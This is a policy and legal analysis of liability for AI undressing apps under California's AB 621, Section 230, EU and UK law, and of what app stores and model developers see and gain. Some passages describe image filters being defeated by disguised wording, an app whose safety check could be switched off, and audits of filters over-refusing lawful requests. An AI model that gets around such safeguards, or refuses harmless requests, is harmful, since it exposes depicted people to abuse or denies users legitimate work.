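Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, had already sued the operators of undressing websites. His office announced in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) that one defendant, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000. Many operators are harder to sue. An analysis of the bill that became AB 621, prepared for the California Legislature, describes them as frequently "anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof" (judgment-proof means having nothing a court could collect). Apple and Google are much easier to find and can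 pay a judgment.

### Knowledge, notice and penalties under AB 621

Chiu relied on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. California already let people sue anyone who made and disclosed a fake sexual image of them without their consent. AB 621 also lets them sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" such conduct. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite a known, serious risk, so a company could be liable without knowing about a particular picture.

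Proving what a large company knew is difficult, so the statute lets a person shown in an image, or a public prosecutor, send the company evidence that its services are keeping a "deepfake pornography service" in operation. The notice must name the service and describe how the company helps it. If the company doesn't take all necessary steps to stop helping within 30 days, a court will presume that it broke the law. Chiu counts as a public prosecutor, so his letters could have started the 30-day period if they contained the required evidence.

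The Tech Transparency Project cannot start that period, although it has found more of these apps than most prosecutors will. Its reports can only help show what the companies knew. The notice procedure is also slow compared with some sellers. Each notice has to name the service at issue, and the operator of the disguised apps that WIRED exposed could, at its peak rate, have registered well over 100 websites in 30 days.

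Chiu's larger difficulty is that the law defines a deepfake pornography service as a website, app or other service "the primary purpose of which" is to create fake sexual material, and these developers advertised face swapping. He could look for advertisements elsewhere, or records of what customers made, to show that the primary purpose was to create fake sexual material. If he failed, he would lose the presumption and have to prove knowledge or recklessness directly. He would probably also have to show that customers had published the pictures, because the basic violation requires both creating and disclosing them.

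The law is much stricter when an app does meet the definition. The operator counts as having created and disclosed the images, and a court presumes the operator knew there was no consent unless it can produce the depicted person's express written consent. Telling users not to make non-consensual images is no defence. About a third of the unsafe apps in the face-swap audit had terms forbidding this, but those terms wouldn't help an app whose primary purpose was pornography.

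A victim who wins can recover the defendant's profits, plus either her actual losses or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, with the maximum rising to $250,000 for malice. A prosecutor can seek an injunction and $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed. The statute doesn't define a violation, so without malice Apple could owe $200,000 if each of its eight apps counted as one, or $25 million if each of a thousand pictures did. An injunction might worry Apple more than a $200,000 penalty, which is trivial for a company its size, because a court could then influence what it sells.

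### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

AB 621 exempts conduct protected by federal law and explicitly mentions Section 230. That 1996 law generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. California couldn't have overridden Section 230 even without this exemption.

Section 230 gives an app store a plausible defence. The app and its listing come from a developer, so a complaint that Apple should have removed them looks like a complaint about publishing someone else's material. Chiu stresses payments and commissions in his letters, probably because those are part of Apple's and Google's own business. The main legal uncertainty in his case is whether a court would separate selling an app from publishing it.

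The provider of a hosted model has a weaker defence. A user supplies the photograph and the request, but the provider's model makes the nude, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company for material it helped to create. Grok's account on X also posted the pictures. On 16 January 2026, California's attorney general demanded that xAI, the developer of a general-purpose tool, immediately stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He cited the state's civil laws as well as the criminal law on images of children.

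A model hub's position is closer to an app store's, because users upload the files it hosts. The developer of an open-weights model publishes its own file, so it can't say that the file came from somebody else. But the user makes the picture on a separate computer, so a plaintiff would still have to connect the developer to the picture.

The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, does little to fill these gaps. It criminalizes knowingly publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, but its 48-hour deadline for removing reported images applies only to platforms where users share content. The Act does not cover making such an image and keeping it on a phone, or selling the tool that made it. ComplexDiscovery contrasts American and British regulators, who focus on content people have already posted, with the European Union, whose rule applies earlier, to the system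 that generates the content.

### What copyright law says about dual-use tools

Partly because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, American courts have said far more about tools for copying films and music than about tools for making fake nudes. In copyright cases, the courts distinguish between tools in much the same way as the app stores do.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable for customers' illegal copying of programmes. The Supreme Court refused because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. The decision rejected a capability test, under which a maker would be liable merely because its product could be used to infringe.

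*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that worked with any kind of file but that people mostly used for copyrighted music and video. The Court held the distributor liable because it had taken "active steps" to encourage copying, including marketing its software to users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for piracy. This is a purpose test, but a court can consider more evidence than a store page. The Court did not adopt a safeguard test, since it said in a footnote that failing to filter would not by itself make the seller of such a dual-use product liable.

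The Court narrowed the doctrine further on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers whom music companies repeatedly reported for illegal downloading, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records a 9–0 vote to reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), this kind of liability, called contributory infringement, requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement". Serving the public while knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough.

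In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) reads the majority as apparently rejecting an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution could make a company liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to those two routes. She thought the earlier cases had left room for liability for ordinary aiding and abetting, the theory in Chiu's letters.

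*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't settle how a court should read a state statute on intimate images, though Apple could cite it as a persuasive comparison. If its rule applied to fake nudes, a store that knew some customers were misusing a face-swap app wouldn't be liable as long as it didn't encourage them. But Justice Thomas supported the rule partly by observing that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, and California did say so expressly in AB 621.

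The comparison with the video recorder also fails because the provider of a hosted image model can refuse one request and accept the next. Sony had no contact with a Betamax after selling it, so it couldn't have stopped one customer from copying a film while letting another record the news. An open-weights developer is closer to Sony's position once people have downloaded the files, although it could have built some safeguards into the model before release.

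Under copyright law's separate doctrine of vicarious liability, a company can be responsible for infringement if it profits directly from it and could have supervised the infringer, even if it didn't know about the particular case. Courts have applied this doctrine to owners of entertainment venues where performers infringed copyright. In *Cox*, an appeals court rejected a vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Apple and Google can remove an app and take a share of what its customers spend. By analogy, they would be easier to hold liable than Cox was, especially when an app charges for the swap itself.

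The harm also differs from that of copyright infringement. A film studio sells copies of its work, so money is a reasonable remedy when someone makes an illegal copy. A woman whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her hasn't lost sales, and no payment will make them forget the image. This is a good reason to require precautions before the harm occurs, even if copyright law can usually wait for the infringement and then award damages.

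### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, requires precautions. Its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

For adults, the ban concerns realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A company may not put a system that generates such material on the market in either of two cases:

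- Generating it is the system's intended purpose.
- Generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The ban has both a purpose test and a safeguard test, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intended purpose. A developer who sells a photo editor for holiday pictures can break the law if the editor readily undresses people in images and has no working filter. But the capability alone isn't illegal, and the regulation's introductory recitals say that the ban should not stop companies from developing it.

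The safeguards have to "reliably prevent" the harmful output, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. The recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

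Neither Apple nor the EU sets an acceptable failure rate, but the EU's term "state of the art" is more informative than Apple's "appropriate" because a regulator can compare one product with another. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress someone, so a service whose unfiltered editor fulfills them could hardly claim to match the state of the art.

The ban is narrower than the Tech Transparency Project's definition of a nudify app. It excludes cartoonish pictures, people who can't be identified, and partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. An app for trying on swimwear is therefore lawful under this provision. Most of the pictures Grok's account posted on X in the scandal that helped prompt the ban are probably lawful under it too, because Grok usually put people into revealing clothes instead of making nudes. The ban would still apply to some of them, since its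 list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks. AB 621's definition of nudity is even narrower and would also exclude most of Grok's pictures.

The EU text excludes manipulation that does not increase the exposure of "any depicted intimate parts", so the developer of a face-swap app could argue that the exclusion covers putting a new face on a body that was already nude. The better reading is that the app has generated a new intimate image of the woman whose face it added, who was clothed in the only picture of her that it used. The recitals support this reading, because their examples of excluded changes are much milder, such as a new background or better contrast. AB 621 avoids the problem by expressly covering another person's nude body parts presented as the victim's.

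The AI Act's ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone using AI for personal, non-professional reasons isn't a deployer under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate, though criminal law may.

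An app store that lists another company's app is normally neither provider nor deployer. But authorities can have an AI system withdrawn from the market, so the store may still lose the app. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, as well as systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. Grok falls into both categories. National authorities generally supervise other systems, including those of a small developer who rents another company's model.

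Fines for violating the AI Act's ban on AI nudification can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The day after the ban took effect, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the report shows that not all the operators had closed their sites or blocked European visitors in advance.

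### The United Kingdom's offences

Britain has gone further than the EU ban in dealing with individual users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to deliberately make or request an intimate image of someone who hasn't consented, unless the accused reasonably believed they had, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try these cases. South Korea is much harsher, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one.

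Newer British offences deal with the tools. On 15 October 2026 the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, guidance for police on what it calls "nudification tools". The guidance suggests that the police could already enforce the offences or soon would.

The Home Office's description suggests a purpose test, which would cover a developer who sells an undressing app and probably anyone who knowingly supplies one. The offence would be harder to apply to a general photo editor with a poor filter. Prosecutors also have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier when an advertisement promises to undress women than when the case depends on how well a filter worked.

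### What the laws require of each company

The table gives the most likely reading of each law. Courts have yet to test most of these points.

| | AB 621 | Take It Down Act | EU ban | UK tool offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Purpose, with a duty to act after notice | None; judges the published image | Purpose or safeguards | Apparently purpose |
| App store | Stop serving a deepfake pornography service within 30 days, subject to Section 230 | Nothing for the apps it lists | No direct duty for other companies' apps, but authorities can have them withdrawn | Avoid knowingly supplying undressing tools |
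| Provider of a hosted model | Stop serving such a service after notice; don't knowingly or recklessly help users make and publish fakes | Remove reported images if users share them on its service | Have working safeguards and correct failures | Don't make or supply a tool for this purpose |
| Model hub | Much the same as a store | Remove reported images that users have posted | Unclear for models it runs for others; less likely to cover files alone | May be liable for knowingly supplying such models |
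| Open-weights developer | Little, unless it also helps run a service | Nothing for the model | Reasonable safeguards before release, and correction where feasible | Don't release a model made for this purpose |

None of these laws bans a general image model just because somebody could misuse it. The EU's law comes closest, but it still lets developers keep the capability if they add adequate safeguards.

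The hub's position in Europe is uncertain because the ban applies to AI "systems", and a model file without an interface may be only a component of a system. A Hugging Face Space has an interface, so it looks much more like a complete system. But a user publishes the Space and Hugging Face runs it, so either might count as the provider. The Commission could usefully clarify both points in its guidelines on the ban, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

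Whether an open-weights developer is liable depends largely on what "significant technical modification" means. Suppose a model won't make a convincing nude until a user adds a small fine-tune that somebody else published. The fine-tune's creator has plainly changed the model, but the user has only combined two files, which may take a few minutes. If regulators count combining them as a significant modification, the original developer is probably not liable. If they don't, developers may have to consider every common add-on before releasing a model.

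### Speech, research and small developers

California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed AB 621 over free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill's incentives do pose a risk to speech. A store earns a small commission from a typical app but faces $25,000 or more for keeping the wrong one, so it may remove any app that a prosecutor names. AB 621 gives the app's developer no procedure for contesting a notice. The worry about officials sending lists to stores also has some basis, since Apple and Google removed apps that let people report immigration agents within hours of pressure from the attorney general.

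AB 621 limits that danger. Only a prosecutor or a person in the images can send the notice, which must include supporting evidence, and the presumption covers only help to services that mainly make sexual fakes. The law also exempts material of political or newsworthy value and constitutionally protected commentary. The EU's legislators defend their ban as "closely tailored" because it is limited to realistic depictions and permits consensual ones. The ban allows a cartoon of a naked president but has no exception for a realistic satirical nude. Still, both laws leave more room for political satire than Civitai's ban on every model of a real person.

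Researchers also worry that testing a filter may involve making the pictures the law prohibits. AB 621's basic violation requires disclosure to the public, so a private test should be safe. The EU recitals expressly allow testing for child abuse material where national law gives the tester a defence. They offer no such exception for images of adults, but the ban protects identifiable people, so a tester can use pictures of invented ones, as Daffalla and colleagues did. Invented faces can't be used to test whether a filter recognises a particular celebrity, though.

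The objection from small developers is strongest for open-source software. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April, before the EU adopted its ban, that developers who take appropriate precautions and don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes should not be liable when others misuse their systems or break through the safeguards. It asked for clear rules on who is liable and possibly extra protection for open-source developers.

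The adopted text meets much of this objection. Safeguards have to be reasonable for the system, and under the recitals, regulators should consider how the developer released it, for example as open source. Developers still have to respond, as far as feasible, when people get past their safeguards. The AI Act also limits fines for small companies to the lower of the two maximums instead of the higher, so a developer with €1 million in annual turnover would face a fine of at most €70,000.

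Cost is a weaker excuse for developers who run their own service, because free nudity detectors and face-matching software already exist. Keeping up with the state of the art is harder, because a two-person company may struggle to match a large laboratory that greatly improves its filter. Regulators could interpret "reasonable" to require less of a small company, but a fake nude does the same harm to the person in it whatever the size of the developer.

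## What reviewers and model developers know, and what each gains by acting

A California prosecutor can put a store on notice about an undressing app, and a European regulator can fine a model's provider for lacking safeguards. Both laws work better if the company can see the abuse for itself and has a reason to look for it. Stores, model developers and hubs see different parts of the same abuse, and acting on it costs them very different amounts.

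### Who sees what

| | What it sees | When | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The listing, the build, any images a reviewer makes, complaints, and the developer's account history and sales | Before listing and at each update; complaints and sales at any time | Reject an update, remove the app, close the account or hold back payments, but not refuse a single request |
| Developer of a hosted model | Every request, uploaded photograph and result, and the account that sent the request | As each request arrives | Refuse the request, withhold the result, suspend the account or retrain the model |
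| Model hub | Files, descriptions, public code, uploaders' accounts and complaints; also requests and results for models it runs | From the moment of upload; requests as they arrive | Remove a file, close an account or filter the models it runs, but do nothing about downloaded copies |
| Developer of open weights, after release | Download counts, other people's fine-tunes, complaints and press reports, but no requests or results | Long after the misuse, if ever | Release a safer version or ask hubs to remove harmful fine-tunes, but do nothing about existing copies |

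App stores have better records of who is selling a product than developers of hosted models do, but those developers know more about what customers do with it. When a small chat app turned out in April to be making partly nude pictures with Grok, Apple had records of the app developer's account and sales, while xAI had received the requests. Apple could connect these records by requiring app developers to name the model behind an image app when they submit it, then forwarding complaints to the model's provider.

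A provider that rents out its model may see less than the table suggests, because all of an app's requests can arrive under the app developer's account. The provider can still refuse a bad request, but it can't tell which of the app's customers sent it. To suspend one repeat offender without cutting off the app's other customers, it needs the developer to label each request by customer.

Developers that see abuse don't always act on it, either. xAI received every request sent to Grok, and Grok's account posted the results publicly, yet the undressing continued for more than two weeks before X barred it.

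An open-weights developer has full control until release and almost none afterwards. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, anticipated a similar problem with file-sharing software. As programs stopped depending on a central service that a court could shut down, he expected people harmed by them to pursue the programs' authors and demand software that could be recalled or altered by its authors after customers had it. A developer can't recall a model file. The closest it can come is to host the model instead of releasing the file.

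### Safeguards that only a model's developer can apply

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training pictures. A model trained without explicit images cannot easily produce a convincing nude. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, cite Stable Diffusion 2.0 as an example of this approach. They also report that retraining a large model is expensive and that removing pictures can change its behaviour in unexpected ways, including by introducing new biases. The safeguard stays in downloaded copies unless somebody fine-tunes the model on the missing material. It does not prevent face swaps, because the user supplies the nude body.

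Developers can also alter a finished model so that it stops producing a particular kind of content. According to Riccio and colleagues, this works well for some unsafe material, but carefully written requests can defeat it.

A developer that hosts the model can also put checks around it. Checking the written request takes the least computing, because it happens before the model starts generating an image. Checking the uploaded photograph can detect a nude body or an apparent child. Checking the generated image catches requests that looked harmless, but only after the developer has used the computing time to make it.

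To act on repeat offenders, a developer needs a record of each account's requests. Riccio's group found Midjourney, a commercial image generator, particularly hard to audit because repeated flagged requests could get the researchers banned. The risk of a ban would deter an academic more than a determined abuser, who can open another account. Still, abuse can be quite concentrated, as Cui's group found on 4chan, but much of the material there came from open-weight models, whose developers have no accounts to suspend.

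Tests from 2026 suggest that the basic checks work when developers use them. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse plain requests that most of the editors tested on Hugging Face carried out. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, the April report on store searches, describes an app that refused to remove a woman's top, citing its safety guidelines, and then quickly put her in a bikini. The filter was working, but its developer had set it to block only nudity. The developer of another app had apparently built a check and then made it optional. That app displayed a message that its "security check" was off, asked the user to confirm being over 18, and made the nude image.

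These testers tried only a few plain requests on each product, so their results don't show how often the better filters fail. Hugging Face's text filter, at least, did noticeably worse when its makers disguised the wording.

Filters also refuse lawful requests. In a 2024 audit, Riccio and colleagues sent 161 requests to each of five image models, mostly asking for realistic pictures of people in situations that carry some social stigma. The models or their filters blocked 24% of the 805 attempts. "A person with severe acne" and "an obese person" were among the subjects blocked most often, though neither has much to do with safety.

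That 24% comes from requests the researchers chose for their sensitive subjects, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary customers were refused. Of the 161 requests, 43 concerned artistic expression, including artistic nudes, which some of the companies openly prohibited. The models are also old for this field. Written rules are probably still a poor guide to what a filter does. Of the five companies, only Midjourney and OpenAI had guidelines that prohibited even non-explicit nudity. Yet Midjourney blocked the fewest requests, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which the researchers used through a Microsoft website, blocked the most.

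A filter aimed only at undressing real people should refuse far fewer lawful requests than one aimed at nudity in general, because it can allow nudes of invented people. Hugging Face's filter wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests, though its test set was very different from the one in the audit. At that rate, a service that handled ten million harmless edits a day would still turn away 100,000 of them.

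### What Apple and Google earn from these apps

Apple and Google take a share of what customers spend inside apps. The standard rate has been 30%, with lower rates for some developers. Bain & Company's *Gaming Report* says Google agreed this year, in a legal settlement with the games company Epic, to cut its standard rate to 20%, and to 15% under certain conditions.

The apps in the April report had $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to AppMagic. That is probably what developers received, not what customers paid. Long (2026), in *2026's top 10 grossing mobile games (so far)*, explains that AppMagic's estimates exclude the store's cut. GameDev Reports' *Weekly Gaming Reports Recap* (2026) says they exclude both the store's cut and taxes. If customers did pay $122 million in total, commissions of 15% to 30% gave the stores $18 million to $37 million.

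If developers received $122 million after a commission at rate *r*, customers paid 122 / (1 − *r*) million dollars before tax, and the stores kept 122*r* / (1 − *r*) million, or about $22 million at 15% and $52 million at 30%. The Tech Transparency Project doesn't say whether its figure is before or after commission, but AppMagic usually reports revenue after commission, which makes this higher range more likely.

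Neither range is precise. AppMagic's *Mobile Market Landscape 2026* (2026) says the firm estimates revenue from apps' positions in the stores' charts. Long and GameDev Reports both rely on AppMagic, yet their figures for one game in January 2026 differ by about 10%. The revenue also includes ordinary uses of the apps, so the stores earned less from undressing than it suggests. But it leaves out advertising, and Apple sold search advertisements for some of these apps.

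The sum is tiny for Apple and Google. TweakTown's *Mobile apps made $3.8 billion more than games in 2025* cites estimates by Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, that customers spent $85.6 billion on non-game apps and $81.8 billion on games in 2025. Sensor Tower's *State of Gaming 2026* (2026) states that its revenue estimates include the stores' share, so at 15% to 30%, Apple and Google would have taken $25 billion to $50 billion. They earn as much as the lifetime commission on April's apps in seven to nine hours.

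San Francisco's city attorney told WIRED that the two companies had probably made "millions of dollars" in commissions from such apps, InternetUA reports. He is very likely right, but a few million dollars is not a plausible motive for either company to keep the apps.

How the companies earn this money may matter more to a court or a customer than how much they earn. One app that Apple advertised in its search results made four topless versions of a test photograph, then asked for a subscription before the user could download them. Anyone who subscribed at that point was paying for the nude images, and Apple would have taken its share. The Tech Transparency Project asked both companies what they do with revenue from apps that break their rules, and neither answered.

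The stores have much more at stake in AI apps generally. AppMagic estimates that ChatGPT's app earned $2.33 billion in 2025, 19 times the lifetime revenue of April's apps, and that revenue from generative AI apps rose 273% that year. ChatGPT refuses plain undressing requests, so a store could enforce a demanding safeguard test without losing the app. A capability test would be expensive, because the 135 apps on the October list had earned $3.9 billion over their lifetimes. On AppMagic's usual basis, the stores' share of that would be $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion, about 3% of a year's commissions. Apple and Google can easily afford to lose every app sold for undressing people, but they have a financial reason to resist a rule that would also remove popular photo editors.

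### Other reasons for a store to act or wait

Reputation is a stronger motive for Apple than commission. Each published list of undressing apps weakens its claim to run a safer store. But because this motive depends on publicity, it gives Apple more reason to remove the apps a reporter has found than to look for others.

Apple also takes a legal risk when it removes an app. Hoodline's *Bay Area X-Rated Chatbot Maker Smacks Apple With App Store Lawsuit* (2026) describes a startup that makes sexually explicit chatbots and sued Apple for removing its apps and freezing more than $500,000 in payments. The startup wants a judge to order Apple to restore the apps. One such case could cost Apple far more than it earned from a typical small image app, but Apple closes so many developer accounts that it evidently doesn't worry much about lawsuits from small developers. A large rival poses a greater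 risk because it can present a removal as an attempt to suppress competition. Apple was already fighting a suit from xAI when Grok's pictures began to spread.

Testing would be affordable. AppMagic counted more than 1.4 million new releases across the two stores in 2025. Games made up 72% of them, which leaves about 390,000 other apps. If reviewers spent half an hour trying to misuse each one, the work would take roughly 110 people working for a year and, at $100,000 each, cost about $11 million. Most of those apps can't edit a photograph, so far fewer would need testing, although updates and repeat tests would add work. AppMagic finds that only about a tenth of releases attract any real attention from users, so a store could begin with those.

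Cost therefore doesn't explain why outsiders ran these tests before the stores did. The stores may have held back partly for legal reasons, since their reviewers would have to make fake nudes. They may also have avoided testing because a company that tests an app can no longer say it didn't know what the app could do.

American law once openly rewarded that kind of ignorance. Zittrain recounts two defamation cases against early online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed the company couldn't screen uploads and had no reason to know about the offending newsletter. Prodigy lost in 1995 because it presented itself as a family service and removed objectionable messages, which the court thought made it responsible for the messages it left up. The court acknowledged that companies might respond by screening less. Congress reversed the result with Section 230, but new laws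 that depend on what a company knew could bring the problem back. California's notice procedure partly avoids it, because a prosecutor can tell a store what it has chosen not to find out.

### What model developers gain and lose

Safeguards on a hosted model affect the developer's own product. Each wrongful refusal annoys a customer who could go to a competitor, and some customers want what the filters block. xAI advertised its "spicy" mode, and use of Grok's image tool surged during the undressing craze, a bigger gain than an app store ever gets from the abuse of one app.

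The developer can also lose more than the store. The European Union's ban puts no direct duty on stores for other companies' apps, but it allows fines of up to 7% of a provider's worldwide turnover. A company whose only turnover was the $2.33 billion that ChatGPT's app earned in 2025 could be fined about $163 million, more than the highest estimate of the stores' lifetime commission on April's apps. A provider whose customers include schools or large employers also has a commercial reason to keep its model out of this kind of news, which may be why several of the largest providers refused such requests before the ban applied.

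Small developers who rent a model, or run a free one, may by contrast earn little from an app. The dress-up app in January's report had more than 10 million downloads, but Tech Transparency Project puts its revenue at only a little over $100,000, roughly a cent per download. A developer earning that much has little money for safety staff and not much to lose if the app is removed. But basic fixes are inexpensive, and this developer quickly released one for Android. After the April tests, an Istanbul company likewise said it had added safeguards to its face-swap app, and that it had been "not previously aware" of what the app could do. That may be true, but a developer would also say it if liability depended on knowledge. Either way, the company could have found out in a minute by trying its own app.

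An open-weights developer earns nothing when someone uses a downloaded copy, so it neither profits directly from abuse nor loses sales when the model refuses a request. It gains from wide adoption, which a heavily restricted model may not achieve. After release, it has almost no financial reason to look for misuse and little power to stop it. Law or public pressure can change what such a developer does only before release.

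Hubs depend on people who upload models, and strict rules drive them away. Civitai kept models of real people through years of criticism and banned them when it needed a new payment processor. Hugging Face has more to lose than Civitai from a reputation for hosting undressing tools, but it serves developers who expect to publish whatever code they like.

### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. He called them gatekeepers if they could disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, but Zittrain argues that many disputes about the internet fit the same framework. Kraakman set four conditions:

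1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter the people who commit it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little private incentive to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Of the four conditions, only the first has the same answer for every party, because it concerns the misconduct. The harm is plainly serious. Penalties reach some offenders, such as a pupil whose classmates know who made the picture, but many users are anonymous and many sellers are abroad.

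| | Too little incentive of its own? | Can it stop the misconduct reliably? | Can it detect it at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes, until publicity arrives | Only for new customers who come through the store | Yes for a missing filter; much harder for a weak or disguised one |
| Developer of a hosted model | Varies; some refuse by choice, others have sold the feature | Largely, for its own model | Yes, since it already receives every request |
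| Model hub | Apparently | Largely for models it runs, if it filters them; not for downloads | Yes for popular models it runs; harder for unlabelled files |
| Developer of open weights, after release | Yes | No | No |

Blocking the easier routes should prevent some abuse even while harder ones stay open, since so many people on 4chan asked others to make pictures instead of running a free model themselves. It therefore seems too strict to read the third condition as ruling out everyone just because a person refused by one service can try another or download a model. No one has tracked what users do after a refusal, so how much abuse blocking prevents is unknown.

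Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeepers that act as bouncers and those that act as chaperones. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, while a chaperone has a continuing relationship with its clients and can influence what they do. A store acts as a bouncer when it rejects an app because the listing promises to undress people. The developer of a hosted model is better placed to be a chaperone because it handles repeated requests from the same customers.

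Kraakman's third role is the whistleblower, who tells the authorities. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers only to report clients they suspect of wrongdoing. A similar rule for image tools would bring together what the store knows about sellers and what the provider knows about requests. It would work badly if a report could be used as proof that the company had known about the abuse, because companies would then try not to become suspicious. Lawmakers could address this by protecting companies that report promptly.

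Kraakman's framework also considers harm to innocent third parties. When Apple removes a photo editor, everyone who used it for holiday pictures can no longer reinstall it. A filter on a hosted model affects fewer people at a time, but to run it the provider has to examine everybody's photographs, including intimate ones that people took of themselves. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) criticises the traditional theory for treating the people whom gatekeepers control only as possible wrongdoers, with little attention to their rights. Zittrain also cites Assaf Hamdani's argument that online gatekeepers would block too much if they were strictly liable for everything they let through. Both arguments are good reasons to judge a company by whether its precautions were reasonable, and not by whether a single picture got past them.

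### Whether to rely on stores

App stores can act against some sellers that model providers can't. A developer can download an open-weights image model, run it on a rented server and sell access through an app. Neither the model's original developer nor any other model provider handles the requests, but Apple or Google can still refuse to list the app. If open models keep improving, more sellers will be able to work this way, and app stores' decisions will matter more.

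Apple and Google also control an account that the developer needs and, usually, the money. They can compare payment details across hundreds of apps that claim to come from different developers. They can also withhold money a seller has already earned, as Apple did to the chatbot startup, which makes disposable apps less profitable. Their contracts can give them the right to inspect a developer's safeguards. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already require large firms to reserve inspection rights over the businesses they deal with and to punish violations. It calls this method promising for agencies that are short of resources. A regulator would also need to supervise only two companies instead of thousands of developers.

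The same work warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Apple already closes accounts with little explanation. A legal duty to remove more apps, without a duty to explain decisions or hear appeals, would make honest developers even more dependent on a process they can't see.

The stores are also losing control over payments. Bain & Company found that three-quarters of the highest-earning mobile games now run their own web stores, compared with 12% in 2019. Games are a different business, but an image app can also sell through its own website. When it does, the app store has no record of the sale and no payout to freeze. The operator of the hidden network showed that developer accounts can be disposable too.

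The main argument against relying on stores is that abuse happens one request at a time, but a store can only accept or reject a whole app, usually after seeing a few of its pictures. A filter on a hosted model covers every app and website that uses the model.
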